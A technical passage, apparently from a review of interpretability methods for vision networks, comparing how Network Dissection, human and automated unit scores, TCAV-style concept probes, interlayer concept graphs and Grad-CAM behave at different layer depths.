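Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 describable units in conv1 and 98 of the 126 in conv2. In conv5, parts, objects and scenes account for 151 of the 194. Much of this change happens well before the last layer, as the number of object units rises from 22 to 109 between conv2 and conv3. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the deeper layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

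Layers at the same depth of the same architecture can detect quite different kinds of concept, depending on the training task. The same team examined AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or colouring in grey ones. At conv5, these networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it received only grey images.

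The number of unique detectors also depends on how many units a layer has. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the width of conv5 from 256 to 768 units, they found many more unique detectors at about the same classification accuracy, although widening it further added little. Since deep layers usually have more units, raw counts favour them. Dividing by the number of units corrects for this, perhaps too strongly, because several units in a wide layer often detect the same concept.

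### Why shallow layers can look less meaningful than they are

For the last two rows of the table, raters saw a label and fifteen images with highlighted patches, without knowing whether a person or Network Dissection had supplied the label. They accepted 37% of the method's labels at conv1 and 71% at conv5. The lower figure doesn't show that conv1 units mean less, because raters accepted 82% of the human phrases for the same units. People could describe many conv1 units that the method couldn't. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of units in the lowest layer well.

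Broden has 1,286 entries for objects, parts and scenes but only 90 for colours, textures and materials. It has no category for edges, orientations or curves, so a unit that responds to one of these patterns can only be labelled with a listed concept in which the pattern is common. For example, people described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", while the method labelled it "crosswalk".

The formula puts colours at a further disadvantage, which a longer list of concepts would not fix. By construction, the unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a colour covers a share $q$ of the pixels, and $q$ is larger than that, then even a unit whose whole mask lies on that colour cannot score more than

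$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{0.005}{q}$$

Eleven colours divide all the pixels among them, so the average colour covers about 9%, and a unit can score at most 0.055 for it, barely above the cut-off. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit can pass for that colour. A shallow layer full of good colour units could therefore have very few detectors.

Some newer methods don't need labelled pixels. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) take the images that activate a unit most, crop them to the relevant part, and convert the crops to vectors with CLIP. They then average these vectors and find the closest text label, leaving the unit unlabelled if none is close enough. Anyone can therefore add "horizontal edge" to the list of labels without marking pixels. However, the result depends on how well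 CLIP represents low-level terms, so human raters would still need to check the labels for shallow units.

### Rotating a layer

Concepts line up with single units far more often than with random directions in a layer's activation space, so units don't match concepts merely because almost any direction would. Earlier researchers had found no difference between single units and random combinations of units. To test this, Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 activations at each position of AlexNet's conv5 by a random rotation matrix $Q$, which made each new unit a weighted mix of all the old ones. The new units yielded 80% fewer unique detectors than the originals, and partial rotations caused smaller losses.

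The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by $Q^\top$ undoes it and the rest of the network then produces exactly the same outputs as before. A network can also learn directly from the rotated activations. Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers after the rotation and reached 51.7% accuracy in classifying scenes, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without it.

The neighbour tests would not change either. For any two feature vectors $x$ and $y$,

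$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x^\top Q^\top Q\,y = x \cdot y$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. Vector lengths stay the same for the same reason, and so do cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. Every vector keeps the neighbours it had.

A layer can therefore lose four fifths of its unique detectors while its neighbour lists stay identical. This matters when comparing depths, because two layers may represent the same concepts and differ only in how they spread them over their units. A similar loss may happen in ordinary training. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, greatly reduced the number of unique detectors in AlexNet but left its accuracy about the same. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it helps the network rotate its units during training.

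The rotation test compares units only with random directions, so it doesn't show that units are the best directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, explanations based on principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) are more complete and easier to understand than those based on single units.

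### Testing whether people can recognise what a unit responds to

Another approach needs no list of concepts. It tests whether people who have seen what activates a unit can predict its response to new images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses a two-choice task for this. A participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Given two new images, one of each kind, the participant picks the one that activates the unit strongly. Chance accuracy is 50%. The study tested 767 units from nine networks, some of them vision transformers, with about 30 people per unit, and collected over 130,000 responses.

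People chose correctly about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. In most of the networks, a layer's depth was a poor guide to how well people did on its units. The exceptions were the two networks trained on image–caption pairs, as in CLIP, whose deeper units were clearly easier to recognise.

The test could easily have missed a moderate trend, because the team sampled only 84 units per network, or about two per layer in a network like ResNet-50. The apparent conflict with Network Dissection may therefore not be real.

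The 80% figure also overstates how well people understand a unit. When the new images came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, people's performance fell sharply in both retested networks. Units that were easy to recognise in the original task were not necessarily easy to recognise in this one. Network Dissection has a similar limitation because it uses only the top 0.5% of activations, so a unit that both methods identify with dogs may also respond moderately to many other things.

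Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, repeated the test with 80 units each from ResNet-50 and VGG16 and tried to prevent a shortcut. Suppose a unit responds to fish scales, and its strongly activating images all show fish while its weakly activating ones show monkeys. A participant can then get the right answer by ruling out the new image with a monkey, without recognising that the unit responds to scales. Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly activating images from the same classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes where necessary. They say this only partly solved the problem.

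With this control, the correlation between a unit's depth and how well people recognised it was 0.09 in ResNet-50 and 0.24 in VGG16, neither significant after correction for multiple tests. The team also tested directions learned from the layer's activations, each combining several units. For these the correlations were 0.35 and 0.38, both significant. One explanation is that deep layers contain more recognisable concepts but spread them over several units, so a test of single units misses the improvement. The samples are too small to be sure, because with 80 units a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.30.

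### Automated scores

Replacing the participants with a program makes much larger samples possible. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard image-similarity measure to choose between the two new images. The measure's choices matched human ones reasonably well in the early layers of ResNet-50 but not in later ones. It is therefore unsuitable for comparing depths, since a difference between layers could come from the measure itself.

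Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a similarity measure fitted to human judgments. Call the strongly and weakly activating example images $E^+$ and $E^-$, and the two new images $q^+$ and $q^-$. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity of an image $q$ to the examples in $E$, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

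$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the team set using 5% of the units with human scores. The average of $p$ over 20 such tasks is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score. Its correlation with the human scores is 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. To test the score on new data, the team picked the units with the highest and lowest scores in two networks and then ran the human test on them. People did about as well as the score had predicted.

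They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and, unlike in 2023, found that the score depends on depth. It starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily and drops again in the last tenth. When the team sorted convolutional and linear layers into 30 groups by depth, the correlation between depth and the groups' average scores was 0.85. But averaging removes most of the variation between layers, and for individual layers the correlation was 0.43. The group averages also all lie between roughly 0.78 and 0.90, so depth has a real but modest effect on how recognisable a layer's units are.

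Even this modest effect may not be entirely due to depth. Wider layers also score higher, and deep layers tend to be wide. The fish-and-monkey shortcut also raises scores under this formula, because $p$ rises whenever the wrong image resembles the weakly activating examples. This may raise the scores of deep units most, since their top images more often come from a single class.

### How much people gain from ruling out the wrong answer

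In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this shortcut. They repeated the 2023 task but replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer. In the original experiment, people had done slightly better on ResNet-50 than on this transformer, but subtracting each network's baseline reverses the order. The experiment doesn't show whether the baseline also varies between layers of one network. If it does, comparisons between depths need the same correction.

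In the team's own study, participants see images that strongly activate a feature, along with heatmaps of where it responds, then either click where they expect it to respond in a new image or describe it in words. Neither task includes a wrong image that participants could rule out. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people on features from six vision transformers. Four of these were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many later uses, and their features were harder to recognise than those of an ordinary image classifier of the same size. Features were easier to recognise when their activations were concentrated in a small part of the image. Across the six models, this concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy in the clicking task. However, six models is a small sample, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found no reliable relationship of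 this kind when they compared individual units.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a foundation model, but it came last in the clicking task. Anyone who browses a unit's top images is likely to think its meaning is obvious, and this result is a reason to distrust that impression. The study looked only at the last layer of each network and included no convolutional networks, so it provides no evidence about depth. But the same two tasks would work at any layer of a convolutional network and would give a cleaner comparison than the two-choice task.

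### What a unit detects and how clearly

Network Dissection's layer-by-layer results are compatible with the weak effect of depth in the human tests, because Network Dissection measures what kind of concept a unit detects, while the human tests measure how clearly people can recognise it. A shallow unit that responds to green patches and a deep unit that responds to dogs detect different kinds of concept, but nine example images would make either one obvious. A unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is confusing at any depth.

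Both patterns appear in the AlexNet data. Among the units that people could describe, the share that stand for parts, objects or scenes rises from 4% at conv1 to 78% at conv5. The share of all units that people could describe rises much less, from 59% to 76%, with a dip to 49% at conv2.

The two properties may even move in opposite directions during training. Zimmermann and colleagues tracked their automated score while a ResNet-50 learned to classify ImageNet. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, mostly because of the deeper layers, and then declined as the network became more accurate. They have no definite explanation but suspect that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, which people recognise immediately, and later replaces them with detectors for more complex patterns. Several of the units with the largest declines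 are in the last stage, where one would expect object detectors.

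## Finding concept directions and tracing their influence across layers

Scores for single units miss any concept that a layer encodes across several units. This probably happens often, since Broden alone has far more concepts than the 256 units in AlexNet's conv5. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) measures how much of a concept the best single unit misses.

### Combining units

Like Network Dissection, they mark the positions where each unit is in the top 0.5% of its range. But instead of keeping only the best unit for a concept, they learn a weight $w_k$ for every unit, so that the weighted sum predicts the concept mask:

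$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

The term in the sum is 1 where unit $k$ exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function $\sigma$ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the predicted mask covers the positions where that value exceeds one half. The second task is to tell whether an image contains the concept at all, and for this the method weights each unit's average activation instead. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit on new images.

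| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting the concept in an image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi attribute the failures behind the decline in the first row mostly to concepts with too few training examples and to objects covering less than 1% of the image, which are hard to mark on a coarse grid. The decline therefore may not mean that deep units match concepts more exclusively. Even colours benefit from combining units, with scores up to four times those of single units.

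A subset of a layer's units is usually enough to detect a concept. When conv5 units were used to mark a concept's pixels, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Concepts also share units. For example, one conv5 unit responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it helps to mark all three animals.

The weights learned for a concept form a direction in activation space. When the weights were trained to mark the concept's pixels, the directions closest to "dog" were "cat" (cosine similarity 0.81) and "horse" (0.73). When they were trained to detect the concept in an image, the closest were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). What a direction represents therefore depends partly on how it was fitted, even for the same concept.

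### From a linear probe to a TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find concept directions without pixel labels. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), needs a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images. In one case, 30 images per concept were enough. A linear probe, a classifier with a flat boundary, learns to separate the two sets' activations at a chosen layer. The concept direction $v$ is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the concept images.

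The next step asks how a class score would respond to a small move in that direction. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activation for image $x$ and $h_k$ is the rest of the network up to the score for class $k$, the directional derivative is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

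In the earlier imaginary layer with two units, bird heads activate both units (3, 3), wheels only the left one (3, 0) and leaves only the right one (0, 3). No threshold on a single unit can separate heads from both of the others. But the two activations add up to 6 for heads and 3 for wheels or leaves, so the line $a_1 + a_2 = 4.5$ separates heads from the other two. The direction perpendicular to that line, scaled to length one, is $v$ = (0.71, 0.71).

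Now take four photographs of the class "robin" and compute the gradient of the robin score for each:

| Photograph | Gradient | Directional derivative | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.49 | yes |
| 2 | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.21 | yes |
| 3 | (0.02, −0.01) | 0.007 | yes |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.6) | −0.35 | no |

The TCAV score is 3/4. The third photograph counts as much as the first, although its derivative is 70 times smaller. If all four derivatives were 0.007, the TCAV score would be 1 even though the concept would hardly affect the class score. TCAV therefore measures how consistently a concept raises a class score, not how strongly.

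Even two random sets of images produce a direction. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues retrain the probe, typically 500 times, with different random images and discard the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5. The results that passed included an influence of "red" on fire engines and of "female" on aprons. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, one kind of aneurysm had a fairly high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. This was informative because the network often mistook mild cases for the next grade up.

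### How the choice of layer changes the score

Each layer needs its own probe, and the results can conflict, partly because of how the network computes class scores. After stage 4 of ResNet-50, only an average and a weighted sum remain, so the gradient of a class score is the same for every image, and the TCAV score for any one direction has to be 0 or 1. At shallower layers, the gradient varies between images, so intermediate scores are possible. A jump from 0.7 to 1 at the end of the network may therefore come from this constraint rather than from the concept.

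Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, identify a more general reason. They call two directions consistent if adding one at the shallow layer always has the same effect as adding the other at the deep layer. Writing $g$ for the part of the network between the layers, this means

$$g(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

for every input, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the input's activations at the two layers. A single ReLU shows why this fails. Suppose $v_1$ adds 1 to a unit just before the ReLU. If the unit was at 2, the output rises from 2 to 3. If it was at −3, the output stays at 0. No fixed $v_2$ can match both. Two directions labelled "striped" in different layers are therefore different things, and different scores for them don't imply that either is wrong. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

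They also show that a direction can represent more than its label. A "striped" direction may partly encode "red" if the two concepts often occur together, and it may encode stripes on the right of the image if that is where they appear in the example images. When they applied these checks to a skin-cancer classifier, entangled concepts made the explanations uninterpretable, and the choice of images without the concept substantially affected what the directions meant.

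*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove the disagreement by building one Global Concept Activation Vector per concept. The method first compresses the directions from all layers to a common length, using a separate autoencoder (a network trained to compress and restore its input) for each layer. Another network then pulls together the directions for the same concept from different layers and pushes them away from directions trained on random images. A third network merges them into one vector. The autoencoders then convert this vector back into a direction for each layer, which is used in the usual TCAV calculation.

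The scores became much more uniform across layers. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019, and the mean fell from 0.463 to 0.373. For "striped", the standard deviation fell from 0.185 to 0.042, and the mean from 0.783 to 0.699. The paper also reports a range ratio, but some of its values exceed 1, which is impossible under the stated formula if scores lie between 0 and 1. The standard deviations are therefore safer to use.

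Uniform scores are only weak evidence that the scores are better, however, because the merging step is trained to reduce this variance. In one test without the terms that keep the new directions close to the old ones, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer, so they were consistent but meaningless. The full method avoids that collapse, but its scores aren't always sensible. He and colleagues give "zigzagged" as an example of a concept irrelevant to zebras, yet its global score equals that of "striped" in ResNet50V2 (both 0.597) and exceeds it in MobileNetV2 (0.628 against 0.600).

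A single vector is a poor choice for comparing depths, because a concept may influence a class more at one layer than at another, and the method is designed to reduce such differences. It may still be convenient for someone who wants one answer per concept. Part of the original disagreement may also be noise that significance testing can remove. In the 2017 work, the test rejected "dotted" directions that gave high zebra scores in one GoogLeNet layer.

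### What high probe accuracy can hide

Probe accuracy on new images seems an obvious way to check whether a direction represents its concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues also used it to estimate where in the network concepts appear. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects rose with depth, which fits the usual account that early layers detect edges and later layers detect objects.

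But a probe can be accurate without having learned the concept. Most photographs of horses also contain grass, so a probe for "horse" can do well by detecting grass. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a probe can be using such cues. They trained probes for 148 object concepts from Broden on a layer in the last stage of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without it.

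After training an ordinary horse probe, they ran it on further images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses. They tested this second probe on real horse images, although none of its training images contained a horse.

These second probes averaged 74% accuracy across all the concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which occur in similar rooms. So an accuracy of around 80% doesn't rule out that a direction mostly represents something other than the concept.

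This doesn't mean that background accounts for most of the accuracy. The false positives are images that the first probe scored as horse-like, and some may show cows or dogs, whose legs and fur also help to recognise a horse. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define spurious cues broadly, as any that predict the concept without being necessary for it. Their visualisations do point to background in particular cases. The "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the "building" probe often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

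The probe can easily learn such shortcuts because it has far more weights than training images. The layer outputs 100,352 numbers per image, and the probe has a separate weight for each. With only 100 training images, many boundaries separate the two sets perfectly, and training can produce one that isn't based on horses.

### Probes trained on masks

One remedy is to train the probe on the concept's location. A segmentation-based probe computes the weighted sum of channels separately at each of the 49 positions and learns to predict whether that position lies on the object. Another remedy is to use the same weight for a channel at every position, which makes the probe translation-invariant and reduces the number of weights to 2,048, one per channel. The two can be combined, and a mixed probe averages the standard and segmentation-based directions.

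Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compare these probes on several measures. Hard accuracy is accuracy after replacing the background of each test image with a random image that doesn't contain the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that lies inside the concept mask. Robustness measures how little a change to the image, such as flipping it or replacing its background, moves the activations along the concept direction:

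$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z_i|}{\lVert\Delta z_i\rVert}$$

where $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the activations for image $i$. The results are averages over five repetitions.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Standard, translation-invariant | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
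| Segmentation-based | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Segmentation-based, translation-invariant | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, translation-invariant | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The probes rank quite differently on accuracy and hard accuracy. The standard probe drops from 83% to 55%, close to guessing, when the background stops being informative. The plain segmentation-based probe loses only about four points, but it starts much lower. Translation invariance helps both kinds on nearly every measure and requires nothing extra, so it seems a sensible default for convolutional networks. The mixed version keeps the highest ordinary accuracy and loses little on the other measures.

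None of the probes is well aligned in absolute terms, although the measures probably exaggerate the misalignment. A horse pasted onto a random background is an unusual image, so the network's features may degrade before they reach the probe. The segmentation score depends on object size, because evidence spread evenly over the image would score only the fraction of the image that the object covers. It also penalises deep layers for their wide effective receptive fields, because a position just outside the mask may still respond to the object.

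Robustness scores need the most careful interpretation. In a space of 100,352 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given change, so it would score about 0.997 without representing any concept. A high score is useful only if the direction also does well on the other measures.

Masks introduce their own bias. For "car", the segmentation-based probe favoured shiny metal, which is in the right place and covers much of the object but hardly defines a car. The standard probe used wheels as well as road.

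These results also weaken the earlier evidence about depth. Deep feature vectors take in more of an object's surroundings, so rising accuracy for "horse" could partly reflect better detection of "pasture". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers where the "dog" direction did not clearly favour dog breeds in a TCAV test, and they suspect poor alignment rather than missing information. They haven't measured alignment systematically across layers, so it is unknown how much of the rise in accuracy with depth would remain after accounting for poor alignment.

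### Linking concepts between layers

Even a direction that aligns well with a concept shows only that the layer contains information about that concept. TCAV also measures how the class score responds to changes along the direction, but it covers only tiny changes and doesn't show what happens between the layer and the output. Kim and colleagues (2026), who cluster feature vectors, use an Interlayer Concept Graph to try to trace which concepts in one layer contribute to which concepts in the next.

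The graph uses the cluster centroids as its concepts. To describe a feature vector $x$ with only a few of them, Kim's team uses Lasso regression, which chooses the coefficients $u$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Vu\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert u\rVert_1$$

The columns of $V$ are the centroids. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to exactly zero. For example, a vector from a bird's chest might be reconstructed as 0.8 times a "red" centroid plus 0.3 times a "feathers" centroid. In each layer, the graph keeps the concepts that contribute most to the class score.

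To link a shallow concept to a deep one, the method rebuilds the shallow layer's activations from the centroids and runs them through the part of the network between the two layers. It then measures how closely the result points towards the deep concept $v_t$:

$$S = \sum_i u_{it}\cos(\tilde{x}_i, v_t)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the resulting feature vector at position $i$, and $u_{it}$ is the deep concept's original coefficient there. The alignment score gives more weight to positions where this coefficient is large.

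The remaining task is to divide this score among the shallow concepts. Since a plain gradient measures only local sensitivity, the method uses integrated gradients, which scale the whole shallow layer from zero up to its actual value and average the gradient along the way. The contribution of shallow concept $q$ at position $p$ is

$$u_{pq}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\alpha\hat{X})}{\partial u_{pq}}\,d\alpha$$

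where $\hat{X}$ is the rebuilt layer, and adding up the contributions over all positions gives the strength of the link. For a simple case, suppose the score equals a coefficient $u$ until it reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $u = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives the concept no credit. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole score.

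### Testing the links

Kim and colleagues tested these links by deleting shallow concepts, starting with those estimated to be most important. They used 100 validation images and six blocks of ResNet-50, from the end of stage 1 to the end of stage 4. After setting each concept's coefficient to zero, they ran the result forward to the deep layer and recorded the best match to the deep concept at any position. If the importance estimates are right, the match should fall quickly. They also ran an insertion test that started with no concepts and added the most important ones first, so the match should rise quickly.

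Integrated gradients produced the steepest fall and the fastest rise of the attribution methods compared. The insertion curve sometimes exceeded its normal value of 1 because concepts that support the target were inserted before those that oppose it.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between layers because it comes from intervening on the concepts and observing the effect. But the test ranks attribution methods and doesn't validate any particular link. It also uses the rebuilt activations, which miss a considerable part of the original ones. Finally, it measures the match to a deep concept rather than the class score, so a link could pass even if the deep concept barely affected the decision.

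### From "red" to "house finch"

The best example of a path through several layers is a photograph of a house finch, a small bird with some red plumage, against a mostly grey background. In the graph, a cluster labelled "red" in a shallow layer feeds one labelled "bird chest" in a deeper layer, which supports the class "house finch". Red covers little of the picture, but according to the graph, the classification depends heavily on it. The red plumage helps distinguish the house finch from similar-looking classes, which share other concepts such as "round head".

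This case illustrates how a deep concept can carry information from shallow layers. Someone who looked only at the last stage might conclude that the network recognises the bird by the shape of its chest and miss the role of colour. The graph also gives a plausible explanation for a single decision, which is useful for debugging. In another example, it traces the misclassification of a tiger cat as a boxer to dog-like features in the upper part of the image.

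One case can't show how common such routes are, or even that this one is labelled correctly. The "red" cluster might respond to reddish-brown feathers but not to a red car. Kim and colleagues call their explanations plausible and don't claim formal causal identification. A direct test would recolour the chest grey in many house finch photographs and, as a control, recolour an equally large patch elsewhere. If the graph is right, only recolouring the chest should greatly weaken both the "bird chest" concept and the class score.

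### Concept Relevance Propagation

An earlier method traces similar routes using single channels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that contributed to it. The paper's version blocks every channel except the chosen ones at some layer, so the map shows only the evidence that passed through those channels.

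For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, an ordinary attribution map mostly highlights the head. The separate maps for each channel show that the evidence there comes from channels for a "red spot" and "black eyes", and that a channel for dots on the body matters most. The "red spot" channel also picks up a red stripe in the tail, which would be easy to miss in the ordinary map. Achtibat and colleagues determine what a channel represents by looking at the images where it contributed most to a prediction, rather than those where it was most active.

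This method needs no clustering and loses no information through imperfect reconstruction. However, it treats each channel as a concept, although channels and concepts often don't correspond. It also starts from a class score, which Kim and colleagues criticise because it produces a separate picture for each class. Their graph lets researchers study the links between two layers in isolation, but it involves many more steps where errors can enter.

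In both bird examples, people named the concepts after looking at a handful of image patches, and Achtibat and colleagues call their own naming a subjective understanding. The insertion and deletion tests could not reveal a wrong name, because the name does not affect any of the numbers.

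## Computing an attribution map at one chosen layer

Tracing concepts from layer to layer takes many steps, and most people who want to explain a decision make a single attribution map instead. They usually take it from the last convolutional layer. Shallower layers could give much sharper maps, but Grad-CAM, the most popular method, works poorly on them. Either shallow layers contain little information about classes, or Grad-CAM fails to extract what is there.

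### From CAM to Grad-CAM

The original method, class activation mapping (CAM), comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It works for networks that end the way ResNet-50 does, with an average over positions followed by a weighted sum. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions and $w_k^c$ the weight that links unit $k$ to class $c$, then the class score, leaving out a constant, is

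$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The two forms differ only in the order of addition. The term in brackets is the CAM value at one position, and the average of these values equals the class score. In such a network, the map therefore shows exactly how the score divides among the positions of the last grid.

Networks such as VGG-16 have several fully connected layers after the convolutions, so no single weight links a channel to a class. To use CAM on them, one has to replace those layers and retrain, which costs some accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, put the error of the modified VGG-16 at 33.4%, compared with 30.4% for the original. Their own method leaves the network alone and uses average gradients as weights:

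$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

These formulas also work at layers before the last. For a map at stage 2 of ResNet-50, we run the image through the network and store the 512 activation maps of 28 by 28. We then propagate the gradient of the class score back to that stage, which gives 401,408 numbers, one for each activation. Averaging them within each channel gives 512 weights. The Grad-CAM map is the weighted sum of the activation maps, with negative values in the sum set to zero. Keeping the negative values raised the error in locating objects from about 60% to 75%.

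The reasoning behind the formula is a linear approximation. If all activations in the layer shrank by 1%, the score would fall by roughly 1% of the sum of every activation times its gradient. The share of position $(i,j)$ in that sum is

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM replaces the gradient at each position with the channel's average gradient. At stage 4 of ResNet-50 this changes nothing, because the gradient is already $w_k^c/Z$ at every position. The result is the CAM map scaled by a constant, with negative values set to zero. At shallower layers, the gradient varies between positions, so the average can be a poor substitute.

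Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail, since the fully connected layers lose spatial detail. They then made maps for "tiger cat" at several depths of VGG-16 and AlexNet, and the maps located the cat less accurately at layers closer to the input. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between blocks within a stage but failed to locate the animal in earlier stages, which have finer grids. They explained this by the small receptive fields of shallow layers, which respond only to local features.

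They judged these maps by eye on a few pictures, but measurements show the same trend. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, compared Grad-CAM maps from VGG16 with outlines of 20 kinds of object. The average IoU was 25.3% at the fifth and last stage, 14.0% at the fourth and 10.1% at the first. Most of the drop occurs between the fifth stage and the fourth. The features themselves probably don't lose meaning so abruptly, since in AlexNet, at least, people labeled about as many units as object detectors in the third and fourth layers as in the fifth.

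### One weight for every position

A tiny example shows how averaging can go wrong. Take one channel with a 2 by 2 grid, where the activations $A$ and the gradients $g$ are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the channel responds to fur, the image has a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right, and the class is "tiger cat". A stronger response on the cat would raise the class score, and a stronger response on the dog would lower it. The average gradient is (2 + 0 + 0 − 2)/4 = 0, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight and returns an empty map, even though the channel affects the score at both animals' locations.

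If the gradient on the dog were −1 instead of −2, the average would be 0.25 and the map would have the value 0.25 at both animals. The dog would look as important as the cat, even though the dog's fur lowers the class score.

Such conflicts are more likely in shallow layers, where one channel often responds to both the target and other objects. According to Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, this is why methods with one weight per channel fail there. Lee and Han, in *Libra-CAM*, trace the single weight to CAM, where it made sense because the network itself averages over positions. Later methods kept the single weight for networks and layers without this averaging.

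The problem can affect even the last convolutional layer if fully connected layers follow it, since these can treat each position differently. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network whose classifier receives no information from the lower part of the image. Grad-CAM still highlighted objects there. A channel that gets its weight because of its response in the upper part also adds to the map wherever it responds in the lower part. Most of the related methods they examined have the same flaw.

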